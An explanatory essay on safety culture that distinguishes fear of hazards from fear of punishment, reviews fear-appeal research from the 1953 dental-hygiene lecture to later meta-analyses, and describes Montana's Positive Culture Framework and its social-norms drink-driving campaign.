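# Positive and fear-based approaches to safety culture

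## Two kinds of fear and two meanings of a positive safety culture

An organisation's safety culture is the values, beliefs and habits that determine how much weight it gives safety against other goals, such as output, cost and speed. Managers, regulators and campaigners try to strengthen safety culture in nuclear plants, hospitals, airlines and road traffic, and lately in companies that build AI systems. They disagree about whether to use fear. Some warn people with vivid accounts of accidents or threaten them with penalties, while others avoid fear and rely on shared values, good examples and hope.

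Suppose a night-shift operator at a chemical plant opens a drain valve on a pipe that is still under pressure, and hot solvent sprays across a walkway that happened to be empty. This is a near miss, an event that hurt nobody but easily could have. The plant manager has to tell the staff in the morning. She can put up photographs of burns from a similar accident at another site. She can announce that the next person who opens a line without checking the pressure gauge will be fired. Or she can ask the day crew, who read the gauge aloud to each other before touching a valve, to show everyone how they do it. She also needs to hear about the next near miss, and she knows about this one only because the operator told her.

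### Fear of the hazard and fear of punishment

The photographs make staff fear the hazard, here the solvent and the burns, while the threat makes them fear punishment by managers, regulators or colleagues for making a mistake or speaking up. Writers on safety call both approaches "fear-based", often without specifying which they mean.

Kari Finley, who directs the Center for Health and Safety Culture at Montana State University, uses "fear" to mean fear of the hazard. *Growing Positive Traffic Safety Culture* (Finley, 2025) describes fear-based approaches as attempts to persuade people by stressing the dangers and harms they could suffer. Psychologists call such a message a fear appeal. Finley gives a formula for it: X is something to fear, therefore do Y to prevent X. An example is "Distracted driving is dangerous, so stop texting at the wheel." The plant manager's photographs on their own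 supply only the first half of the formula, the thing to fear.

In the trade press for safety managers, "fear-based" tends to refer to blame rather than to the use of burn photographs. *No Fear Safety Leadership* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2010) warns that accident investigations that turn into witch hunts create a "fear-based" culture, in which workers withhold information that could prevent the next accident. *Fear* (EHS Today, 2015) describes a "fear-driven" safety programme as one that defines success as failing less and often attaches blame and punishment to failures.

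After a scandal over poor care and avoidable deaths at the Mid Staffordshire hospitals, the British government asked the National Advisory Group on the Safety of Patients in England, led by the patient safety expert Don Berwick, to advise on reform. *A promise to learn* (2013), the group's report, contains the best-known sentence against fear in this field: "Fear is toxic to both safety and improvement." The passage that follows is about staff and managers who faced reproach for missing targets and learned that it was "better not to know", not about nurses who were too frightened of infection. Quoting the line against a graphic anti-smoking poster therefore confuses fear of blame with fear of a hazard, as does citing a failed road-safety film as proof that hospitals should stop suspending doctors.

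A person can feel both fears at once, and they can have opposite effects on whether he speaks up. *Fear at work is a hidden safety risk*, an article about mine workers by Lianne Lefsrud, a professor of risk at the University of Alberta, includes a caption stating that many of the miners feared the consequences of reporting hazards more than the hazards themselves. A miner who is afraid of a cracked roof has a reason to report it, but if he is also afraid of his foreman, he has a reason to keep quiet. Making him more afraid of the roof may help him, while making him more afraid of the foreman makes it harder for anyone to learn about the crack.

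Workplaces vary considerably in how much of each fear they contain. La Duke (2012), in *Fraidy cats*, a column for safety professionals, writes that few people in most industrialised countries now do routine work that makes them seriously afraid of dying. If he is right, workers in an ordinary warehouse have little fear of the hazard, and most of the fear their managers notice will be about jobs and blame. A few messages mix the two fears. Finley lists "It won't happen to me" and "I won't get caught" among the beliefs behind risky driving. A crash photograph challenges the first belief and a police checkpoint the second, and a campaign may well use both in the same week.

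### A culture that ranks safety high, and a method without fear

"Positive safety culture" also has two meanings. The older one comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on that year's reactor accident at Chernobyl. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants get the attention they warrant "as an overriding priority". A company that runs a reactor should tell all its staff in a written policy that safety comes before production and project schedules if they conflict.

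American regulators kept this idea and added the word "positive". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) asks everyone who handles nuclear material under the commission's authority to maintain a "positive safety culture", meaning a shared commitment "to emphasize safety over competing goals". It lists nine traits of such a culture. For example, leaders show the commitment in their own decisions, staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, and individuals keep a questioning attitude to avoid complacency.

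"Positive" in this sense means desirable. *Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation*, a literature review by Key, Hu and colleagues (2023) for the US Federal Aviation Administration, points out that every organisation has a safety culture, which can lie anywhere between undesirable and desirable. A yard where the crew mock anyone in a hard hat has a safety culture, but an undesirable one. People often drop the adjective and use "safety culture" to mean the desirable kind. ISHN's *Is your safety culture positive* compares this habit to the way managers speak of a "quality culture".

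This older meaning does not rule out fear. The IAEA's advisers want managers to praise and reward good safety attitudes and to treat errors mainly as experience to learn from. But they accept discipline for repeated deficiency or gross negligence, provided sanctions do not encourage people to conceal errors. They also expect workers to ask before a task what can go wrong and what the consequences of failure could be, which keeps workers aware of the hazard without being a fear appeal.

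The newer use of "positive" refers to the means of getting there. In the National Center for Rural Road Safety's *QA with Jay Otto* (2026), the traffic safety specialist argues that communities should focus more on the good behaviour they already have, since most people want to get home safely and want the same for their families. The Montana centre has turned this idea into a method called the Positive Culture Framework. According to GHSA's *Positive Culture Framework Training*, it builds on values and beliefs that a community already shares. Finley recommends replacing fear in safety messages with joy, empathy, compassion and hope. For campaigns against aggressive driving, the Center for Health and Safety Culture's *Message Guidance* (2026) also recommends a supportive tone that does not judge the driver.

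The distinction between the two fears matters here too, because a method "without fear" may avoid either kind. Finley wants to replace the frightening crash with hope. The National Advisory Group on the Safety of Patients in England also wanted "pride and joy in work, not fear", but it meant the fear of reproach.

A workplace can rank safety highly while relying on fear, or avoid fear while ranking safety low. One plant might stop the line for every doubtful gauge, but also show burn photographs to all new staff and dismiss anyone who disables an alarm. Another might hand out praise and cheerful posters but run the line through every alarm. It is clearer to call a safety culture *strong* when it ranks safety highly, and to call a programme's approach *positive* when it tries to motivate people without fear. Whether the positive approach produces a strong culture is then a question of evidence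 rather than definition.

### What staff believe, feel and do

Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their workplace takes safety. The psychologist Dov Zohar started this line of research in 1980 with a 40-item questionnaire in 20 industrial organisations. Key and colleagues repeat earlier researchers' comparison of culture to a personality and climate to a mood. A change in climate might mean that fewer of the plant's staff agree that "my supervisor would stop the line for a safety problem" in the week after the solvent spray, with the score recovering by spring. Culture shows in whether the operator still reads the gauge at three in the morning, when an order is late and no supervisor is around. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and since most of them work with questionnaires, much of the evidence on "culture" is strictly evidence on climate.

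The manager's three options also depend on what the staff believe they can do. Efficacy is the belief that a protective action works and that one can carry it out. The operator has it if he thinks the gauge will show the pressure and that he can read it through a fogged visor. Psychologists have long argued that people who feel threatened but lack efficacy tend to respond defensively, reducing their fear instead of the danger. The operator might decide, for example, that the burned man in the photograph worked at a badly run site.

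Hope is broader. It is the belief that a good outcome is possible and that there is a way to work towards it. A crew has hope if it believes the plant could go a year without anyone opening a pressurised line and can name the steps for getting there, such as putting gauges at eye level and a second person at each valve. A crew that just expects things to turn out fine lacks the belief that there is a way to work towards that outcome.

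Concern means attending to a risk, with or without feeling afraid. An operator with twenty years' experience can treat every line as live until the gauge reads zero without being scared. A positive approach need not hide the hazard, because one message can express both hope and concern. Users of a training worksheet by Linkenbach (2014), of the Montana Institute, practise combining the two in a single talking point.

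Psychological safety concerns the fear of punishment. It is a team's shared belief that members can speak up or admit an error without being punished or humiliated. In a psychologically safe team at the plant, a new recruit could say at the morning meeting, "I opened the wrong valve", and expect help. Amy Edmondson writes in *Dangerous Silence*, a chapter of her book on fearless organisations, that where psychological safety is low, people notice physical dangers but are afraid to report them. Psychological safety does not excuse recklessness, and many hospitals and airlines pair it with a "just culture", a policy that spares honest errors and reserves sanctions for reckless or deliberate violations.

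Researchers divide safety behaviour into safety compliance and safety participation. Compliance is following the required rules and procedures, such as checking the gauge before opening the valve. A good test of compliance, suggested by the IAEA's advisers, is whether staff follow the procedure strictly even when a quicker method is available. Participation covers voluntary acts for safety, such as reporting a hazard, helping a colleague or proposing an improvement. A manager can order an operator to read the gauge, but cannot realistically order him to notice that it is badly placed and report it. A programme that raises compliance may therefore do nothing for participation, or even damage it, and a study that measures only one does not show what happened to the other.

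### How to tell whether an approach worked

Suppose the manager tries the photographs in one building and the day crew's demonstration in another, and wants to know which did more good. The quickest option is to ask about intentions, with a question such as "Will you check the gauge next week?" This is the weakest evidence, because people who have just sat through a safety talk know the right answer and have not yet had to act on it. Self-reports of past behaviour are a little better, because the operator has had a chance to check the gauge, though he may misremember or exaggerate. Surveys of either kind are cheap and make it easy to compare groups, but Key and colleagues caution that they record self-reported attitudes and perceptions, and that respondents may read the same question differently.

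Observed behaviour ranks higher because it measures what workers did, whether a person standing by the valves does the counting or an instrument does. Observation costs more and needs people who understand the job, and workers may behave better while an observer is there.

Injury counts are in principle the best measure of safety because they come closest to what everyone cares about, but they have two weaknesses. First, injuries are rare. If burns at the plant happen independently and average two a year, about one year in seven will have none by chance, whatever the manager did. Injury counts are therefore good evidence only over many sites or many years. Second, someone has to record the injuries. McKinsey's *Overcoming limiting mind-sets to improve safety* describes a large transport company where new employees learned from colleagues and supervisors to distinguish a "true injury", which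 they reported, from a "bruise", which they did not. A threat of punishment there can lower the recorded number without preventing any injuries. Deaths and hospital admissions are much harder to hide, so their counts deserve more trust than counts of minor injuries.

The number of reports does not fit in this ranking, because it can rise either when people become more candid or when the plant becomes more dangerous. It depends on both how many hazardous events happen and what share of them people report. If the plant logged 5 near misses last year and 40 this year, there may have been 50 events in both years, with the share that staff reported rising from 10 to 80 per cent. Or the share may have stayed at 10 per cent while the number of events rose from 50 to 400.

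Organisations that encourage reporting naturally prefer to read a rise in reports as a sign of candour. NHS England (2013) presented a growing number of incident and near-miss reports from its clinicians as a sign of learning, and stressed that reporting "is not about punishment". According to Occupational Health & Safety, near-miss reports at the Alaska Tanker Company rose dramatically under a no-blame policy, while staff worked more than 14 million hours without a lost-time incident (an injury bad enough to keep someone off work). This fits greater candour better than it fits greater danger. Key and colleagues write that a new reporting programme typically brings a rush of reports, and that the rate may drop later as managers deal with the problems. But a drop can equally mean that people have given up on reporting or become afraid to do it. The National Advisory Group on the Safety of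 Patients in England observed that, in the Mid Staffordshire affair, places with no data came to look safer than places that had it.

Deciding between these explanations requires a count of events that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report them. At the plant, a pressure logger on each drain line would provide one. If the loggers record 50 unsafe openings in each year, the 35 extra reports came from people being more willing to report.

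## Experiments on frightening messages since 1953

Psychologists have tested frightening messages like the plant manager's burn photographs in controlled experiments for more than seventy years. Most of the participants were students, and most of the messages concerned health, from teeth and cigarettes to vaccines and cancer. Few dealt with hazards at work, though one later trial sent warnings to coal miners. But the experimenters could give similar people different versions of a message at random and compare what they did next, which a plant manager can rarely do.

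### The dental-hygiene lecture

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published an experiment on 200 first-year students at a Connecticut high school. They divided the students at random into four groups of 50. Three groups heard 15-minute illustrated lectures on dental hygiene that gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice on brushing, but differed in how frightening they were. The strong version emphasized pain and diseased mouths, and linked neglected teeth to paralysis, kidney damage and blindness. The moderate version described the dangers more mildly, and the minimal version barely mentioned them. The fourth group heard a lecture about the human eye.

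A week later Janis and Feshbach asked the students how they were looking after their teeth, and compared the answers with those from before the lecture. For each group they took the share of students who had moved towards the advice and subtracted the share who had moved away from it. The net gain was 36 per cent after the minimal lecture, 22 per cent after the moderate one and only 8 per cent after the strong one, although the strong lecture left its audience the most worried about their teeth. The group that heard about eyes had no net gain.

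Janis and Feshbach thought the frightened students had tried to reduce their fear rather than take better care of their teeth. *Appeal to fear in health care*, an article on whether clinicians should use such messages, lists the three defensive responses they described. People may stop paying attention, turn against whoever is frightening them and reject the argument, or avoid the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the danger. At the plant, one operator might walk past the photographs without looking, another might decide that the manager is only protecting herself from a lawsuit, and a third might forget by Friday what the poster was about.

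The finding did not hold as a general rule. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, a 1984 review by Boster and Mongeau, describes conflicting results. In some experiments people complied more when the message was more frightening, while in others, like the dental lecture, they complied less.

The 1953 experiment also has weaknesses. The best and worst lectures differed by a net 14 students out of 50, based on what teenagers wrote about their own toothbrushing. The strong lecture was also harder to believe, and a student who doubted that poor brushing would blind him may simply have rejected a weak argument. In a later, even smaller study, Janis and Robert Terwilliger (1962) showed 31 adult smokers either a mild or a severe anti-smoking message. They again found resistance and concluded that strong fear motivates people to resist what they are reading.

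### Witte's model, step by step

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model, which could explain both kinds of result. Researchers still use it, for example in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, a 2026 paper on college students. In Witte's account, a person who encounters a frightening message makes two judgements, one after the other.

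The person first judges the threat's severity, which is how bad the harm would be, and his susceptibility, which is how likely it is to happen to him. If either seems low, he has no reason to think further and ignores the message.

If the threat seems serious, he goes on to judge efficacy, which Witte divides into response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (whether he can carry it out). If efficacy seems high, he controls the danger by taking the action or looking for more information. If it seems low, he controls his fear with one of the defensive responses. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of a driver who cannot imagine leaving his phone alone and comes to believe that he can text safely.

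Suppose the plant manager writes a memo about the solvent spray and can vary both the threat and the efficacy in it.

| Threat | Efficacy | The memo | The response Witte's model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | "Drain lines sometimes hold a little pressure. The gauges are not always reliable." | The operator sees no reason to care and carries on as before. |
| Low | High | "Drain lines sometimes hold a little pressure. The gauge is at eye level and takes ten seconds to read." | He knows what to do but sees little reason to do it, so little changes. |
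| High | Low | "This spray burns through skin, and it crossed a walkway you use every night. The gauges are not always reliable." | He is afraid and sees no way out, so he controls the fear. He may decide that he would hear the hiss in time. |
| High | High | "This spray burns through skin, and it crossed a walkway you use every night. No crew that read the gauge first has ever opened a live line. It takes ten seconds." | He controls the danger and reads the gauge. |

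In the model, threat and efficacy are the reader's beliefs, so a memo's wording only partly determines them. An operator with twenty years' experience may see the burn photographs without instructions and know exactly what to do, while a new recruit may read the fourth memo and still not trust himself to find the right gauge.

On this theory, the dental lecture was a special case. If a teenager has just heard that bad teeth can lead to blindness, better brushing may seem too weak a defence, and he controls his fear instead. But this explanation came after the experiment, and the theory can explain either result if nobody measured or varied efficacy. A proper test needs a full factorial design, in which researchers hand out all four versions of the memo at random, and a record of what people then did.

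*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) pooled the experiments available at the time and found that messages combining strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most, while those combining strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness. This supports the model, but the "high efficacy" group mixed messages about whether an action works with messages about whether people can do it.

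### The average of 248 samples

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is a much larger meta-analysis, covering 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In each sample, one group saw a frightening message, while a comparison group saw a milder message, a neutral one or none at all. The original researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Where they measured more than one, Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged them into a single result for the sample.

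They expressed each result as *d*, a common measure of the size of an effect:

*d* = (average score with the message − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals within a group differ from one another. Across all the samples, people who saw the frightening message scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations (*d*) higher than those who did not, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 of every 100 operators who saw an average fear appeal would score above the median of a crew that had not seen it, compared with 50 if the appeal had no effect. This is a small effect, but a poster costs little compared with a serious burn.

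Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared types of message, behaviour and audience. The most useful comparisons for a safety manager are these:

| Comparison | *d* | Do the confidence intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement / without one | 0.43 / 0.21 | No |
| One-time action / repeated action | 0.43 / 0.21 | No |
| University students / general population | 0.34 / 0.14 | Yes |
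| Text / pictures or video | 0.36 / 0.20 | Yes |

Only the first two differences are statistically reliable, and the second counts against using fear in the plant. Getting a vaccination is a one-time action, but an operator has to read the gauge every time he opens a line. A frightening memo may therefore be more likely to persuade him to sign up for a valve course than to change what he does on a night shift. Fear appeals also worked better on audiences with a larger share of women, and many industrial crews are mostly men.

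Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there were "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. In the main comparisons, only one group of samples had an average effect below zero. The messages in that group mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. Their average effect was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, which is compatible with no effect.

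That conclusion is about averages, and results from individual samples varied far more than chance alone would produce. In a 1966 experiment, the result for 52 smokers was −1.57, a large effect in the wrong direction. At the other extreme, one sample reached 3.01. A manager who runs one campaign at one plant could therefore get a result far from the average.

Tannenbaum and colleagues used the same data to test the 1953 result more fairly. Because one researcher's "moderate" fear may be another's "low", they included only the 21 samples in which a single experiment had at least three levels of fear. High fear did about as well as moderate fear (*d* = −0.05), although the interval, from −0.34 to 0.24, allows for a modest effect either way. The strong lecture's poor result therefore does not generalise, but more fear is not always better either. If one photograph has already conveyed the danger,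 a bloodier one is unlikely to add anything.

How long the effects last is less certain. In about four out of five samples, researchers measured the effects on the day people saw the message. The effects show no sign of fading in samples measured more than two weeks later, but there are fewer than thirty of these.

### Six studies against 248 samples

Two years before Tannenbaum's paper, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a much stricter conclusion. To test Witte's kind of theory directly, they accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, in all four combinations. Six studies qualified.

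In those six studies, making the message more threatening changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with a *d* of 0.31. Raising efficacy helped only when the threat was high, with a *d* of 0.71. When efficacy was low, a more threatening message changed behaviour in the wrong direction, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threats only after pilot studies have shown that their programme raises efficacy.

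The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that frightening messages work when people believe they can do something effective, and their estimates for that case, 0.31 and 0.43, are fairly close. They disagree about other cases, where Tannenbaum and colleagues found a smaller positive effect, 0.21, for messages without an efficacy statement, and Peters and colleagues found no benefit for people with low efficacy.

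Part of the explanation is that a message without an efficacy statement leaves its readers with the beliefs they already had, whereas the low-efficacy message in a full factorial experiment often attacks those beliefs. Many people already know that seat belts work and how to fasten one. One experiment on HIV told some participants that they could become infected even while using a condom. The average reader of a plain warning is probably more confident than someone who has just read that.

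The teams also counted different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes and intentions with behaviour. In a second paper, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2014) cite earlier reviews finding that intentions typically predict about a third of behaviour. They also report that medium-to-large changes in intention usually lead to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed behaviour separately and got results consistent with their overall ones. The interval for behaviour alone ran from 0.24 to 0.63 for messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility. For messages that stressed only severity, as a burn photograph might, it ran from −0.08 to 0.42 and so included zero.

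Each team's inclusion rules limit what its results can show. Peters and colleagues have the better design for testing whether fear needs efficacy to work, because threat and efficacy were the only planned differences between groups within each experiment. But they included only six studies, so a seventh could change their answer considerably. Tannenbaum and colleagues have far more data, but they compare messages with and without efficacy statements mostly across different experiments, which also differed in topic, audience and year.

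Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tried to narrow the gap. They counted only intentions and behaviour, not attitudes, and recorded exactly what each message claimed about efficacy. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, the average effect was 0.31. Messages stating that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that did not. Telling people that the action was easy, or teaching them how to do it, made no measurable difference.

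For the plant manager, this suggests writing "no crew that read the gauge first has opened a live line" before "it only takes ten seconds". Dropping the second sentence would be rash, though, because about two thirds of the comparisons contained no information about self-efficacy, and only one experiment had varied the two kinds of efficacy separately. The later meta-analysis is also not an independent replication of the 2015 result, because Albarracín worked on both and more than half of the earlier sample reappears in the later one.

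Bigsby and Albarracín also examined messages that cast doubt on the recommended action, like the one about condoms. If the stricter view is right, these messages should have backfired, but on average they still moved people in the intended direction (*d* = 0.23 across 17 comparisons). Most studies in the analysis measured only one outcome, often an intention, so this result does not settle how such messages affect behaviour.

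Only three of the 158 comparisons in the analysis were about safety, with an average effect of 0.16. Six were about driving, with an average of 0.13. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a strong correlation of 0.64 between seeing a threatening message and reporting fear, but changing what drivers intend or do appears to be much harder.

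The argument resumed in 2018, when Peters, Ruiter, Kok and two colleagues published an article calling the faith in fear appeals a "false belief". Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, summarises their case. They argued that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals working on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. Seven groups of researchers published replies. The two sides still disagreed afterwards about whether fear backfires on people with low efficacy or merely does little, but they agreed that the effect on such people is small at best unless something else in the programme raises their efficacy.

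Practitioners often miss this point of agreement. For their 2014 paper, Peters and colleagues interviewed 33 people involved in Dutch health campaigns, including campaign developers, politicians and advertising professionals. Many of those who knew that a frightening message needs efficacy thought that mentioning the recommended behaviour was enough. One advertising professional approved of a picture of blackened lungs because "you can do something about it by quitting smoking". That is true, but it doesn't help a smoker who has already failed to quit four times. Similarly, printing "Check the gauge" under a photograph of a burn doesn't help workers if the gauge is behind a pipe.

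### Frightening people for their own good

Some critics would object to fear appeals even if they worked. Bigsby and Albarracín cite Hastings, Stead and Webb (2004) and the 2018 article among the sources that have raised ethical concerns.

One concern is that a photograph of burned skin on a noticeboard can distress people who never agreed to see it, some of whom will have always been careful or will have burns themselves. Defenders reply that a minute of distress is a small harm if it helps someone avoid a skin graft. They can add that hiding an ugly truth from the people who face the hazard would be less respectful than showing them the photograph.

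The strength of that reply depends on how much the messages protect people compared with how much they frighten them. In the 71 of Tannenbaum's samples where researchers measured fear itself, the messages raised fear by a *d* of 1.00 but improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. About 84 per cent of the people who saw the message were more afraid than the median person in the comparison group, but only about 62 per cent did better than the median on the outcome the message was meant to change. The distress is therefore more certain than the benefit. Frightening people can still be justified where the harm is death or disfigurement, but it is hard to defend for a minor hazard.

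Another concern is manipulation, since frightened people may act before they think and a campaigner can exploit this. But fear can also be an accurate response. Someone who feels nothing about hot solvent at high pressure has misunderstood the danger, and a photograph may correct him better than a sentence about second-degree burns. A manager who shows her staff a typical injury from this kind of accident informs them, but she deceives them if she searches the internet for the worst burn she can find and lets them assume it is typical. A reasonable test is whether she would be comfortable telling them how she chose the photograph.

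The objection about fairness is harder to answer. If efficacy matters as much as both meta-analyses suggest, a frightening message gives the least protection to people who can do the least about the danger. A contractor who has no authority to stop the line sees the same photographs as the shift supervisor and feels the same fear, but has fewer ways to act on it. (Climate messages face a similar problem, since one reader's actions barely change the danger.) The photographs can also shift responsibility from the company to the worker, who has to be careful around a valve that the company could have fitted with an interlock, a device that keeps it shut while the line is under pressure. Peters and colleagues' advice to establish efficacy before using threats therefore works as an ethical rule too, and the manager should fix the gauge before she puts up the photographs.

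The large meta-analyses compared frightening messages with weaker threats, neutral messages or no message at all. Their average effect of 0.29 therefore shows that frightening people usually works better than frightening them less, but not that fear works better than gentler appeals to hope or pride. Richard Evans and his colleagues tested a frightening message against a positive one in a study of dental behaviour among junior high school students. The frightening message changed behaviour more than a plain list of recommendations did, but the positive message changed it significantly more than the frightening one.

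## Montana's Positive Culture Framework and its drink-driving campaign

The Center for Health and Safety Culture at Montana State University hopes to achieve in whole communities what Evans achieved with a positive message about teeth. Its method, the Positive Culture Framework, grew out of campaigns at the university that told people that most of their neighbours already behaved safely. One campaign, in 2002 and 2003, targeted drink-driving among young adults and, unusually, had a control region.

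### Four kinds of belief, seven steps and three skills

Ward, Otto and Finley (2019), in *Traffic Safety Culture Primer*, define traffic safety culture as a group's shared belief system, which influences how its members use the roads and what they do to make the roads safer. This definition is based on a causal chain in which beliefs shape deliberate behaviour and behaviour shapes the risk of a crash. A campaigner therefore has to find and change the beliefs that support a risky behaviour.

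Otto, Finley and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance About Belief Change*, distinguish four types of belief. At the chemical plant they might look like this:

| Type of belief | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What a person cares about | "I want to get home to my kids unhurt." |
| Behavioural belief | The physical and social consequences of an action | "If I skip the gauge, I could get burned, or fired." |
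| Normative belief | What others in the group do and expect | "Nobody on nights reads the gauge." |
| Control belief | Whether one is able to do it | "I can't read it through a fogged visor." |

Fear of the hazard and fear of punishment both work through behavioural beliefs, and control beliefs are similar to self-efficacy in Witte's model. That model does not include normative beliefs, which the Montana campaigns concentrated on.

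The centre uses surveys to find the beliefs that matter. In one, 870 adult drivers in Washington State answered questions about driving within two hours of using both alcohol and cannabis. Nine per cent had done it in the past year. Cannabis users who believed that most people often did it were 2.5 times more likely to do it themselves. Ward and colleagues conclude that campaigns should publicise that most people don't. But the belief may be an excuse rather than a cause, since people who drive after using both have a motive to think that everyone does.

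Ward and colleagues set out the process for traffic safety in seven steps:

1. Plan and advocate: raise concern about the problem with local data, and recruit people from across the community.
2. Assess: measure the harm and the beliefs behind it, and list existing programmes.
3. Prioritise the problems that do most harm and seem possible to change.
4. Identify strategies and adapt them to the place.
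5. Pilot them and fix what goes wrong.
6. Implement them across the community, and bring laws and policies into line.
7. Evaluate whether people took them up and whether injuries fell.

The framework also requires skills in leadership, communication and integration, according to *What is the Positive Culture Framework?*, a webinar announcement from the American Public Health Association. Integration means making the strategies support one another. A project on seat belts in seven rural Utah counties shows why this takes work. Nearly all the police officers surveyed said their agency required them to wear a belt, but many admitted they didn't always do so. Over 75 per cent of adults had a family rule about belts, while only about 30 per cent had one at work. Local coalitions therefore targeted police officers, employers and schools as well as drivers. Ward and colleagues reported that observed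 belt use rose significantly compared with other counties, although the final evaluation was still to come.

Ward and colleagues write that real culture change in an organisation of more than a few hundred people typically takes over five years, and that an apparently quick change may soon reverse.

### "Concern + Hope"

The framework grew out of the Science of the Positive, an approach developed by Jeff Linkenbach, who ran the Montana Social Norms Project at the same university. He and Jay Otto, now of the centre, also wrote *Promoting Positive Community Norms*, a guide to raising children safely, for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The guide already set out seven steps and stressed the difference between what people do and what others think they do.

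Linkenbach (2009) calls the fear-based approach "health terrorism", which he defines on a slide in *The Science of the Positive* as "We are going to scare you so badly that you will be healthy!" His own formula, on the next slide, is "Concern + Hope".

The second half of the formula makes most sense in light of the theory of hope that the American psychologist C. R. Snyder developed in the 1990s. Snyder divided hope into agency, the will to pursue a goal, and pathways, the ability to see routes to it. His questionnaire measures the two separately and adds the scores. A rancher who is determined never to drive drunk again, but can think of no other way home from a bar thirty miles away, has agency but no pathway. The phone number of a neighbour who will fetch him would give him more hope, in Snyder's sense, than a speech about his inner strength.

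Hope defined this way overlaps with efficacy, and "Concern + Hope" is similar to the memo that combined high threat with high efficacy. The overlap is only partial because a person can know how to do something and not want to.

Documents from the centre and Linkenbach's associates keep concern alongside hope. *Creating Communities that Balance Hope and Concern* (2017), a guest post on Linkenbach's website, warns that fear can make a community withdraw, but calls for hope "without excluding concern". In *Diving Deeper into Hope*, Ritz (2024) tells trainees to "sit with" the tension between the two. The first task in the centre's seven steps is to raise concern.

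Otto and colleagues give the most specific advice about fear. They warn that frightening messages can lead to denial, one of the defensive responses that Janis and Feshbach described, and recommend exploring hope and joy instead. But they warn that a campaign may not engage anyone if it arouses no emotion, and suggest evoking concern together with the confidence to act on it. In one of their examples, parents imagine what their family would go through if they were killed while not wearing a seat belt, which is hard to distinguish from a mild fear appeal.

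They also accept some fear of punishment. High-visibility policing works, they explain, by making many more people expect to be caught than the police could catch. They suggest that police leaders introduce a crackdown by saying that most local drivers never drive after drinking, that there are still too many alcohol-related crashes, and that officers will be taking extra steps this weekend. The announcement combines a positive norm, concern and a threat.

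So the centre objects mainly to frightening people without showing them how to avoid the danger, and much less to telling them about it. That position fits the experiments on efficacy well. The same experiments give less support to Finley's advice to replace fear, which goes further.

There is a little direct evidence that adding hope helps an unpleasant message work. Mao, Carcioppolo and colleagues (2024), in *Adding hope to mitigate defensive responses*, tested messages meant to make people feel guilty about texting while driving. When people suspected that a message was manipulating them, their intention not to text weakened less if the message also included hope. The study tested guilt rather than fear, and this result concerns people's intentions, not their driving.

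### Correcting beliefs about other people

Linkenbach's drink-driving campaign avoided fear for another reason, unrelated to denial. It used the social norms method, which is based on the idea that people tend to do what they think their peers do. People often overestimate how many of their peers take risks, so telling them the true number should make them more careful.

In *Social Norms Campaign Strategy*, their 2005 report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Linkenbach and the sociologist Wesley Perkins explain why people overestimate how common drink-driving is. We see someone drive home drunk once and assume that he always does it. Friends talk about the one who ended up in a ditch but not the four who took a taxi. News reports and gruesome safety films make crashes vivid, which makes them seem common. A poster of a mangled car may therefore frighten a driver but also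 persuade him that drink-driving is normal.

However, this is more an argument against certain content than against fear. An advertisement could frighten people while mentioning that four in five drivers stay sober, or calmly call drink-driving an epidemic. Otto and colleagues warn that even stories told by people who regret a risky choice can make that choice look ordinary.

The method also works only if most people already behave well, their peers underestimate how many do, and those peers believe the correction. These conditions won't hold everywhere. If only three of the plant's ten night operators read the gauge, the other seven would learn from an accurate poster that they are in the majority. Operators who work side by side may also know accurately what their colleagues do.

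### The MOST of Us campaign

In November 2001, before the paid campaign began, interviewers telephoned 1,000 Montanans aged 21 to 34. About 20 per cent said they had, in the past month, driven within an hour of having two or more drinks, while 92 per cent believed that the average Montanan their age had done so.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because 92 per cent is the share of people who believed that the average Montanan drove after drinking, not their estimate of how common it was. If everyone had thought that 60 per cent of their peers did it, the survey could have shown 100 per cent even though each person's estimate was only 40 points too high. Some of the 80 per cent who denied drink-driving may also have lied or forgotten. Even after both corrections, people almost certainly overestimated how common drink-driving was.

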